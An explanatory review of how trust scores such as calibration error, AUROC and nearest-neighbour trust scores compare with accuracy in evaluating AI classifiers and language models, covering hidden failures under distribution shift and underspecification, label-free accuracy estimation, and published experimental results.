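# Trust scores as a complement to accuracy in evaluating AI models

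## What do accuracy and trust scores measure?

A trust score is a number meant to show how far people can rely on an AI model's output, or on the model as a whole. Researchers compute trust scores from the model itself, its training data or its behaviour in tests, and propose them as a supplement to accuracy, the standard measure of how good a model is. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right. For an agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps using software tools, it is the share of tasks completed correctly. Accuracy depends on the test set, so a model that reaches 90% on one collection of photographs may reach only 70% on another.

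Accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that are correct. It doesn't identify which predictions are wrong, so a hospital may know that a diagnostic model is wrong about one scan in ten without knowing which scans to check. Trust scores are meant to help with this, but several different measurements have similar names, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### The basic quantities

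Most classifiers attach a probability, called the model's confidence, to each answer. An image classifier computes it in its last layer, which turns raw outputs into a probability for each possible label. A language model can also include its confidence as a percentage in its written answer.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that language models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, with more overconfidence on hard tasks and some underconfidence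 on the easiest.

Error ranking concerns only the order of the scores. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score doesn't have to be a probability, so a distance or a count also works. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the confidence that reasoning models report in their own answers is often on the wrong scale but may still rank correct answers above wrong ones.

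In selective classification, the model answers only when its score for a case reaches a chosen threshold and passes the other cases on, typically to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those. The errors that matter most here are wrong answers whose scores were high enough to reach the threshold, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call silent failures in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*.

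### One prediction, a whole model, and a person's trust

A per-prediction score applies to a single output. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) compute theirs by comparing a new input's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. The calculation does not require the correct answer, so an operator can run it while the model is in use and send doubtful cases to a human.

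A whole-model score summarizes many outputs in one number. *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, 2020) gives one example, the NetTrustScore. In its basic form, each correct answer earns credit equal to the model's confidence, each wrong answer earns one minus the confidence, and the score averages the credit over the possible kinds of answer. Computing it requires knowing which answers were right. It therefore describes how a model did on a test, as accuracy does, and doesn't help anyone judge the model's answer for the next patient or photograph. Calibration error and AUROC are also whole-model figures, although they are computed from a confidence or other score for each prediction.

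Accuracy and trust scores do not measure trust in the everyday sense. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust in AI, treats trust as an attitude people hold towards a system under uncertainty, and separates what users perceive from how the system performs. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, 2020) likewise distinguishes warranted trust from unwarranted trust, in which people rely on a model that does not deserve it.

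A trust score computed from a model can differ widely from one collected from its users. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all long since superseded, so the gaps may well have changed in size. Still, the two kinds of score are different data, and a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

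### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose two classifiers each get 90 of the same 100 cases right. Classifier A gives a confidence of 0.95 to each correct answer and 0.55 to each error. Classifier B gives 0.90 to every answer.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 100 cases | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average confidence | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0 |
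| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Errors left after a person takes ten cases | 0 | 9 on average |

B is perfectly calibrated, since it gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. A's confidence is 0.05 too low on its correct answers and 0.55 too high on its errors. Weighted by the number of answers, these gaps give a calibration error of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10. If all of A's answers were put in a single bin, the two gaps would nearly cancel and the error would be only 0.01.

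For the AUROC, pair each of the 90 correct answers with each of the ten errors. In all 900 pairs A gives the correct answer the higher confidence, so its AUROC is 1. B produces 900 ties. A tie conventionally counts as half a success, which gives 0.5. (The formulas that Steyvers and colleagues and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, print count only strict wins, and would give B zero if taken literally. With finely graded scores this hardly matters. With many identical ones it does.)

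If a person takes over the ten least confident cases, A makes no mistakes on the 90 it keeps, because those ten are exactly its errors. B is equally confident in every case, so the ten have to be picked at random and contain one error on average. That leaves an average of nine errors in the remaining 90, a selective risk of 10%, the same as before the review. The two classifiers have the same accuracy and B has the lower calibration error, but the review reduces selective risk only for A.

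A's defect is also easier to fix than B's. Relabeling 0.95 as 1 and 0.55 as 0 makes A perfectly calibrated on these cases without changing its AUROC. *COVER* (2026), a study of selective classification for sleep recordings, states the general rule that a recalibration that always maps higher scores to higher scores preserves their order, so a threshold can still select the same sets of cases. No such recalibration can fix B's defect, because B gives every case the same score and so doesn't rank them.

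*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point in general terms, treating calibration and ranking as independent requirements. The conflict also occurs with real classifiers. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the method that calibrated best overall lowered the AUROC in most cases. This method rounds confidences to a few values, perhaps ten, which creates ties and makes a classifier somewhat more like B.

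The conflict is not inevitable, though. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 523 image classifiers and found that temperature scaling consistently improved ranking. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), this happens because the conversion to probabilities is non-linear, so changing the temperature can reverse the order of two images. The gains described in the 2025 paper are small.

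Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on the use. Ranking is enough for sending the least certain 20% of cases to a reviewer, because one can set the cut-off on a separate set of labelled cases without treating the scores as probabilities. But a doctor who operates when the risk of cancer exceeds 10% needs the estimated risk itself to be right. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change its AUROC, which here measures how well the model separates malignant from benign tumours, but it would put every patient below the threshold for advanced surgery, including those at extremely high risk.

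A less accurate model can be preferable if its confidence scores rank its correct predictions above its errors. Galil and colleagues imagine one stock-market model that is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction, and another that is right only 40% of the time but assigns 0.6 to its correct predictions and 0.4 to its errors. An investor who acts only on the second model's 0.6 predictions never acts on a wrong one, but has no prediction to act on in 60% of cases. The model's AUROC of 1 does not reflect this limited coverage. Galil and colleagues report a milder example among real classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no confidence threshold raises its accuracy above 95% on the images it keeps, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% whenever it keeps fewer than half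 of the images.

### What "complementary" can mean

A trust score is complementary to accuracy if it gives information about failures that accuracy does not already give. In practice people make three claims under that heading, each stronger than the one before:

1. The score differs between models of equal accuracy.
2. The score predicts a named failure better than accuracy alone does.
3. Using the score leads to better decisions.

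The two classifiers show that models with equal accuracy can still differ. Rabanser and colleagues start from the same observation about agents, that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. But a difference between equally accurate models is not enough to make a measure a trust score. Such models may also differ in their number of parameters, and parameter count would not be a trust score without evidence that it is related to failure.

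A score provides that evidence if it predicts a type of failure that evaluators specified beforehand. A model might mislabel a familiar kind of image, mislabel an image after a distribution shift, when the data no longer resemble its training data, or, as an agent, complete a task once and fail it on the next attempt. A score may predict one of these failures and be useless for the others. A's confidence can be used to identify its errors in these 100 cases, but may not work on another hospital's scans. A score's incremental value is how much it improves the prediction of failures when added to accuracy.

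Accuracy is a weak baseline for per-prediction trust scores. It is one number for the whole test set, so it cannot rank cases, and any score with an AUROC above 0.5 does better. The model's own confidence is a fairer baseline and is usually available without extra work. It is harder for a whole-model score to improve on accuracy, because accuracy varies from model to model and may already predict much of what goes wrong, especially when the score's formula includes accuracy.

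It is harder still to show that a model improves decisions. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good ranking and good calibration together do not establish that doctors should use a model, and that no AUROC is high enough to make a model useful by itself. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, but whether it helps them depends on how harmful it is to give advanced surgery for a benign tumour or to withhold it for a malignant one. A threshold of 10% implies that up to nine women with benign tumours may have advanced surgery for each woman with a malignant tumour who has it. Whether that is acceptable is a medical judgement that cannot be made from the model's statistics.

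There is also direct evidence that a better signal may not improve decisions. In a further analysis, Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with low confidence and "I am sure" with high. People's estimates of the model's correctness improved in both calibration and ranking, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. The matching was simulated by selecting from responses already collected, and most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A warning helps little if the person receiving it has no better answer. Likewise, the ten cases that classifier A hands over become correct answers only if the reviewer can solve them.

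### Scores that stand in for accuracy

Trust scores have another use. When nobody has labelled the test cases, researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the model's confidence separately for each class, because the raw values tend to be too high. They then use the corrected values to estimate accuracy and related measures on unlabelled data. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) attempts something similar using a classifier's ordinary outputs, without further training.

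An estimate of accuracy made without labels succeeds to the extent that it matches the accuracy that labels would give. A score that complements accuracy has to measure something accuracy leaves out. The simplest estimate of accuracy is average confidence, and it works very well for the two classifiers. It gives 0.91 for A and 0.90 for B, and the true accuracy of both is 0.90. Although the estimate for B is exact, B's confidence cannot be used to identify any of its errors.

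The substitute also depends on assumptions that may fail just when people need it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that methods of this kind commonly assume that the inputs may change but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. If that relation changes, for example because a new disease produces the symptoms of an old one, B can keep giving 0.90 to every case while its accuracy falls, and its average confidence will not reflect the drop.

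## Which failures can high accuracy hide?

Accuracy weights every test case and every error equally, and researchers usually draw the test cases from the same source as the training data. High accuracy can therefore hide four kinds of failure: errors concentrated in one group of cases, reliance on a shortcut, a loss of accuracy under distribution shift, and rare severe errors among mild ones. Detecting each kind requires different information.

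### Errors in one group

If a group makes up 5% of the test set, a model can be right on only 60% of that group and still have an overall accuracy of 95%, provided it is right on 97% of the other cases. To find the problem, evaluators need to know which group each case belongs to and have enough cases from each group to compare.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ten classifiers of skin conditions that differed only in the random starting values of the last training stage. Accuracy varied more between classifiers within some skin types than on the whole test set. Chance alone was unlikely to produce the spread for one type, with 798 images (p = 0.03), but could easily have produced it for another, with 437 images. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and one p-value of 0.03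 among four tests is weak evidence.

A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how such errors can distort an estimate of a drug's effect. AI annotators read medical notes and record which patients reacted badly to an antibiotic. One annotator misses 25% of the reactions among patients on a new drug and 1% among patients on the old one. Another misses 3% on the new drug and 30% on the old one. Their accuracies are almost the same, 93.6% and 93.8%. The true regression coefficient for the new drug's effect is 1.0, but the first annotator's records give 0.37 and the second's give 1.43. An annotator that gets 15% of all labels wrong at random gives 0.62, which is closer to the true value than either.

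### Shortcuts and changed conditions

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but isn't what the task is about. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that models tend to learn correlations that hold in the training data, and perhaps in the test set, but fail on data from elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help on photographs from the same clinics, so relying on them raises accuracy. But they would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor had examined the patient. Photographs of lesions without ink would expose the problem, and records of how the clinics collected the training images might too.

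*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why trained classifiers come to depend on features such as the background of a picture, even in easy tasks that they could solve without those features.

Perhaps the crudest shortcut is to give the same answer every time. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a very small language model, Qwen3:0.6B, had an overall accuracy of 54.8%. It was right 99.7% and 87.8% of the time on the two kinds of question whose answer was "yes", and 16.0% and 3.0% on the two whose answer was "no". If "yes" were the right answer to nine in ten questions, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of about 85%. Splitting the results by correct answer reveals this shortcut without any new questions.

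Distribution shift can also cause failures when no one has identified a particular shortcut. An ordinary test set doesn't contain the new conditions, so evaluators have to collect or imitate them. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was right on 75.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 19.7% of heavily pixelated versions. How much this drop matters depends on whether users will give the model such images.

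### Rare severe errors

Two medical models may each answer 95% of questions correctly, while one makes harmless slips and the other sometimes recommends a dangerous drug. Detecting this difference requires a record of consequences, or at least an expert's judgement of how bad each wrong answer would be. It also takes many cases, because a dangerous answer that occurs once in a thousand consultations will be absent from a random sample of 200 about 82% of the time. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark that grades the potential harm of clinical advice, is motivated by this limitation of sampling.

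*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) uses 200 radiology questions for which clinicians marked the high-risk answer options. When the models also received accurate evidence written by clinicians, mean accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. If every high-risk error is also a wrong answer, these errors made up about 45% of all errors before and 44% after, so they fell roughly in proportion to errors overall. The evidence that safety and accuracy diverge comes from the study's other conditions, in which document retrieval, longer prompts and extra computing time improved some of the measures without the same improvement in safety.

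*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a deployment in real consultations. Average performance was high, but 7.8% of encounters still contained actively harmful recommendations. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those cases, although a later review found no patient harmed as a result.

Judgements of severity also have problems. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a jury of language models flagged as critical 13.4% of one model's answers on one medical benchmark and 2.9% on another. The jurors differed widely, and one scored social harm at about twice the jury's average. *No-Harm-Jury* concludes that benchmark accuracy is an insufficient proxy for safety, but its data can't establish this because the study did not measure the accuracy of the answers.

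### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

The best-known demonstration that equally accurate models can behave differently is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On MNLI, a test set made in the same way as the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs.

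McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set for catching models that rely on crude rules. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. The rule fails when subject and object are swapped, since a doctor may visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On these examples, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On similar examples with prepositional phrases, it ranged from 4% to 76%. But on passive sentences where the rule fails, no copy scored above 4%. Repeated training runs can reveal differences between copies, but finding a weakness they all share requires suitable test sentences.

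The differences seem to reflect what the copies learned. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples lie in a different low-error region of the space of possible weights from copies that failed badly. In principle, someone could sort the copies into two groups by examining their weights, but they would still need sentences like those in HANS to learn which group handles syntax better.

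D'Amour and colleagues generalized the point in 2020. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They trained 50 ResNet-50 models with different random seeds, and fine-tuned a larger classifier, BiT, 30 times. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses. ObjectNet is a separate collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings.

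| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The runs differed far more on some of the distorted images than on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which run would do best on the distorted ones. It was a somewhat better predictor for BiT on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The differences between runs are also small compared with the loss they share. Every ResNet-50 lost about 56 points on pixelated images, whatever its seed.

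In another experiment that bears directly on trust scores, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Neither calibration nor accuracy measured only on the familiar cameras would have revealed this difference.

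These experiments used models that are now outdated, but newer ones show similar differences. Yang and Wang compared language models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models of comparable accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. These figures include questions where two models gave different wrong answers, so they overstate how much the models differ in which questions they get right.

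Yang and Wang had eight language models score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme, and the estimated effect depended on the model. All eight sets of scores showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

Differences between models can also cancel out in a benchmark's total score. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two 70-billion-parameter models whose totals differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at putting adjectives in order, and the other at logical deduction. Two smaller models differ by four answers on a 250-question task, but one is ahead when the correct option is labelled A and the other when it is labelled C.

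In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance can make conflicting predictions for the same patient. Models with higher capacity conflicted less because they were more accurate. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested language models on several wordings of each question. Ranking all the models by accuracy gave similar results to ranking them by the share of questions they solved under every wording (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, of 0.83 to 0.93). But in 53% of the 118 pairs whose average success over the wordings differed by at most two points, the model more likely to succeed at least once was less likely to succeed every time.

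Some differences between training runs are only noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the study estimates that only 0.21 points reflect real differences in quality, with the rest due to the particular test questions. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the differences were mostly real. This noise can't explain a range of 0% to 66%, but it could explain a gap of half a point. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that claims that one medical-imaging model beats another need stronger evidence than usual, because retraining either model with a new seed may change the result.

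### Naming the test set

McCoy and colleagues discovered the weakness in BERT by measuring its accuracy on HANS. Accuracy can also reveal failures when it is measured separately by skin type, or on photographs that are blurred or come from an unfamiliar camera. A claim that accuracy misses a failure is therefore incomplete unless it names the test set, because the claim is often true only of the usual one.

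If labelled examples of a suspected failure exist, evaluators can measure accuracy on them directly, so a trust score has to add something to that measurement. A score that only distinguishes the good copies of BERT from the bad ones adds little to the HANS results. It would be more useful if nobody had thought of testing sentences with the subject and object exchanged. Accuracy on any single test run does not capture the severity of an error, a fault in the training data that has not yet changed a prediction, or an agent's failure to repeat an earlier success.

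### When the new cases have no labels

If nobody has labelled the cases from the new conditions, evaluators can turn to the methods of estimating accuracy mentioned earlier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose one called average thresholded confidence, which works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases from the old source that it did not see in training. Suppose it is 90%.
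2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves 10% of these cases below it. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled cases from the new source and count those below 0.70. If 25% are, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

The cases below the threshold don't have to be the wrong ones, as long as there are as many of them as there are errors. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated either, since only the order of the cases affects the estimate. But the method only works if confidence varies between cases. Classifier B from the earlier example gives 0.90 to every case, so no threshold leaves 10% of them below it.

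Garg and colleagues tested the method on many datasets. For a classifier trained on ImageNet and tested on photographs that differed naturally from the training images, one version's estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. Estimates from average confidence were off by 6.0 points, with temperature scaling used in both cases. The method did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, such as a breed of dog absent from the training images. Its average error then ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the dataset.

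No refinement can remove this risk entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier or the kind of change, the old data and the new unlabelled cases are not enough to determine the model's accuracy on the new cases. Suppose a clinic begins to see more scans of a certain appearance. Such scans may be arriving more often while the chance that each comes from a sick patient stays the same. Or the disease may have become more common while sick patients' scans look as they did before, which changes that chance. The same unlabelled scans fit both explanations, but the model's error rate differs between them, so a method that estimates it correctly under one explanation will be wrong under the other.

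Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement between models instead of confidence. Two models agree on a case when they make the same prediction, so nobody has to know the right answer. Baek and colleagues took many neural networks and plotted each pair's agreement on the new data against its agreement on the old. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line after a standard rescaling (the probit transform, Φ⁻¹). The models' accuracies fell on nearly the same line. One can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to convert old accuracy into new:

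Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

For CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of a standard set of small photographs, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. It predicts that a model with 95% accuracy on the old images will have 88.6% accuracy on the new ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 87.9%.

The method fails when the points do not form a line. This happened with tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17) and photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam), where a more elaborate version of the method was off by about five points. Baek and colleagues say that it still outperformed the alternatives on such data, but in their own results for the wildlife images, average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.5 points against 5.0. However, a user can see without any labels that the agreement points are scattered, and can then treat the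 estimate with caution.

On the tissue images, models with the same accuracy on the old data had widely different accuracy on the new data. McCoy and colleagues described this situation, in which a measure that adds to accuracy would be most useful. When the agreement line does hold and slopes upward, the formula converts a higher old accuracy into a higher new one, so it ranks the models as their old accuracies did. The estimate can warn a user that every model will do worse on the new data, but it adds nothing to accuracy for comparing the models.

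## Do trust scores find wrong predictions better than the model's own confidence?

Accuracy can't rank individual cases, so the baseline to beat for a per-prediction score is the model's own confidence, which comes with every answer. The nearest-neighbour trust score of Jiang and colleagues also requires storing labelled examples and searching them for each new case. This extra work is worthwhile only if the trust score finds errors that the model's confidence misses.

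### How the nearest-neighbour score works

The score compares the classifier's answer with labelled examples, usually the training data:

1. Around each training example, find the smallest ball that contains k examples of the same class. Jiang and colleagues use k = 10. A large ball means that the example lies in a sparse region.
2. In each class, drop the fraction α of examples with the largest balls.
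3. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining example of each class.
4. Divide the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat". The nearest cat among the training examples is 2 units away, and the nearest example of any other class is a dog 6 units away. The trust score is 6/2 = 3. If the classifier had labelled the photograph "dog", the score would be 2/6, or about 0.33. A score below 1 means a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the label of its closest example, would have assigned a different label. The score is not a probability and has no upper limit.

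Step 2 protects the score from stray examples. Suppose a photograph of a cat was mislabelled as a dog and lies at a distance of 1 from the new photograph. Without step 2, the score for "cat" would fall from 3 to 0.5. The mislabelled example probably has few dogs near it, so its ball is large and step 2 removes it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues' Theorem 4 concerns agreement with the best possible classifier (the Bayes-optimal classifier), which always chooses the most probable class for a given input. The theorem assumes that, for some margin γ, class i is more probable than class j whenever a case's distance to class i is less than 1 − γ times its distance to class j. These distances are measured to the dense region of each class. The examples left after step 2 approximate that region.

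With enough training data, and leaving out a term for estimation error, two things follow:

- If the score is below 1 − γ, the classifier disagrees with the best possible one.
- If the score is above 1/(1 − γ), the two agree.

For γ = 0.2 the limits are 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem doesn't cover scores between them. A score below 0.8 means some other class is close enough to be more probable than the predicted one, so the best classifier would not have made this prediction. A score above 1.25 means the predicted class is more probable than every other. Most of the proof shows that the estimated distances approach the true ones.

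A classifier can agree with the best possible classifier and still be wrong. Suppose that 60% of patients with certain test results have disease A and 40% have disease B. The best classifier answers A for all of them and is wrong 40% of the time. Another classifier that answers A may get a high trust score for all these patients, so a well-calibrated confidence of 0.6 would be a better warning. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that the score predicts misclassification, only that it can detect an unreasonable decision.

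The amount of data needed is another limit. The bound on the estimation error includes a term that shrinks as n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of training examples and D is the number of dimensions. Halving this term takes 4^D times as many examples, which is 64 times as many in three dimensions and over a million times as many in ten. Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound for data that lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, and this bound depends on the number of dimensions of the surface rather than of the full space. So the score could in principle work on photographs with thousands of pixel values, if photographs have this structure and the other assumptions hold.

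### The original experiments

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. On each, they trained a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a logistic regression. In each run, they used half of the data as examples for the trust score and the other half as test cases.

"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" reports that the trust score did better than the model's own confidence at identifying both right and wrong predictions, across the data sets and the three kinds of classifier. For each measure, the researchers counted how many predictions were right among the cases above a given percentile, and how many were wrong among the cases with the lowest scores. They give the results as curves over all percentiles, so there is no single figure for the size of the advantage. They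 tuned α to find errors, using cross-validation on the training data, but did not tune the confidence in this way. This probably matters little, since they found that the results were not very sensitive to α or k.

Another baseline, the nearest-neighbour ratio, compares the distances to the closest and second-closest classes and ignores the classifier's prediction. In the photograph example, the ratio is the same whether the classifier predicts "cat" or "dog", so it can't show whether the prediction matches the closest class. The trust score outperformed this baseline too, so using the classifier's prediction helps.

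Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network for increasingly long periods on Digits, a set of handwritten numerals. The trust score found wrong predictions better than the model's own confidence did, but its advantage shrank each time as the network improved. They conclude that the trust score adds less when the model is better.

On larger image collections the advantage mostly disappeared. The networks had these accuracies on the ordinary test images:

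| Data set | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 99.07% |
| SVHN | house numbers | 95.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | objects in 10 classes | 93.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | objects in 100 classes | 70.48% |

Jiang and colleagues write that the trust score may bring little or no improvement on such high-dimensional data, and they call CIFAR-100 essentially a negative result. High accuracy can't explain that result, because the network got almost 30% of the images wrong, which left plenty of errors to find.

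For these images, the researchers measured distance between outputs of the network's later layers rather than between raw pixels. They tried three versions: the last layer before the conversion to probabilities, the layer before that, and that earlier layer compressed to 20 dimensions. They saw little difference between layers, which doesn't quite fit their statement, in discussing related work, that more heavily processed layers generally work better.

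Trust scores computed from any late layer may improve only slightly on the model's confidence, because the network computes its confidence from the same layers. If the network mistakes a fox for a cat, those layers may already place the fox among the cats, in which case the confidence and the trust score will both be high. Trust scores computed from raw pixels avoid this dependence, but two photographs of the same cat can have very different pixels if the cat has moved.

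### Adding the neighbours to the confidence

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, compared the trust score with confidence again and tried to combine the two. Their method, NeighborAgg, finds the new case's nearest training examples in every class and converts each distance d into a similarity, e^(−d). A small neural network is trained on a separate validation set to predict the right class from these similarities and the classifier's probabilities for all the classes. The score for a case is the probability this network gives to the class the classifier chose.

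The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, averaged over five runs. LetterRecognition involves identifying letters, Landsat classifying land from satellite measurements, and CardDefault predicting whether credit-card customers will fail to pay.

| Data set | Classifier | Confidence | Jiang's trust score | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterRecognition | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
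| LetterRecognition | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| LetterRecognition | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Landsat | Logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Landsat | Random forest | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| Landsat | Neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| CardDefault | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| CardDefault | Random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
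| CardDefault | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |

Jiang's score beats confidence in only three of the nine comparisons, which casts doubt on the claim that it does so consistently on data of this kind. Two of the three wins are over logistic regression, which separates classes with flat boundaries and so makes errors where the true boundary curves. Nearby training points can reveal those errors, but a user in that position might do better to replace the classifier than to monitor it. The third win is over the neural network on Landsat, where temperature scaling alone raised the AUROC of the confidence from 0.844 to 0.871, removing most of the gap.

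The trust score did worst on CardDefault, possibly because customers with similar records often behave differently. The score depends on the nearest remaining example of each class, not on how many nearby customers paid and how many didn't. A classifier's probabilities can reflect that mixture.

Xiong and colleagues' results on images were better for the trust score. Its AUROC was 0.964 on MNIST, against 0.905 for confidence, and 0.870 on CIFAR-10, against 0.837. The two tied on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Jiang and colleagues had found little or no gain on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The results may differ because Xiong and colleagues used shallow networks as well as deeper ones, and weaker networks leave more room for a comparison with neighbours to improve on confidence.

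The combination beat confidence in all nine tabular comparisons, by between 0.004 (the random forest on CardDefault) and 0.138 (the logistic regression on LetterRecognition). Part of this gain could come from the labelled validation cases, which the plain confidence did not use. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained the second network on the classifier's probabilities alone. The full combination still did better on all seven tabular data sets in this test, including gains of 8.8% on SensorLessDrive and 3% on BankMarketing. This test is better evidence of incremental value than a direct comparison of the two scores, because it measures what the neighbours add when the probabilities and labels are already available.

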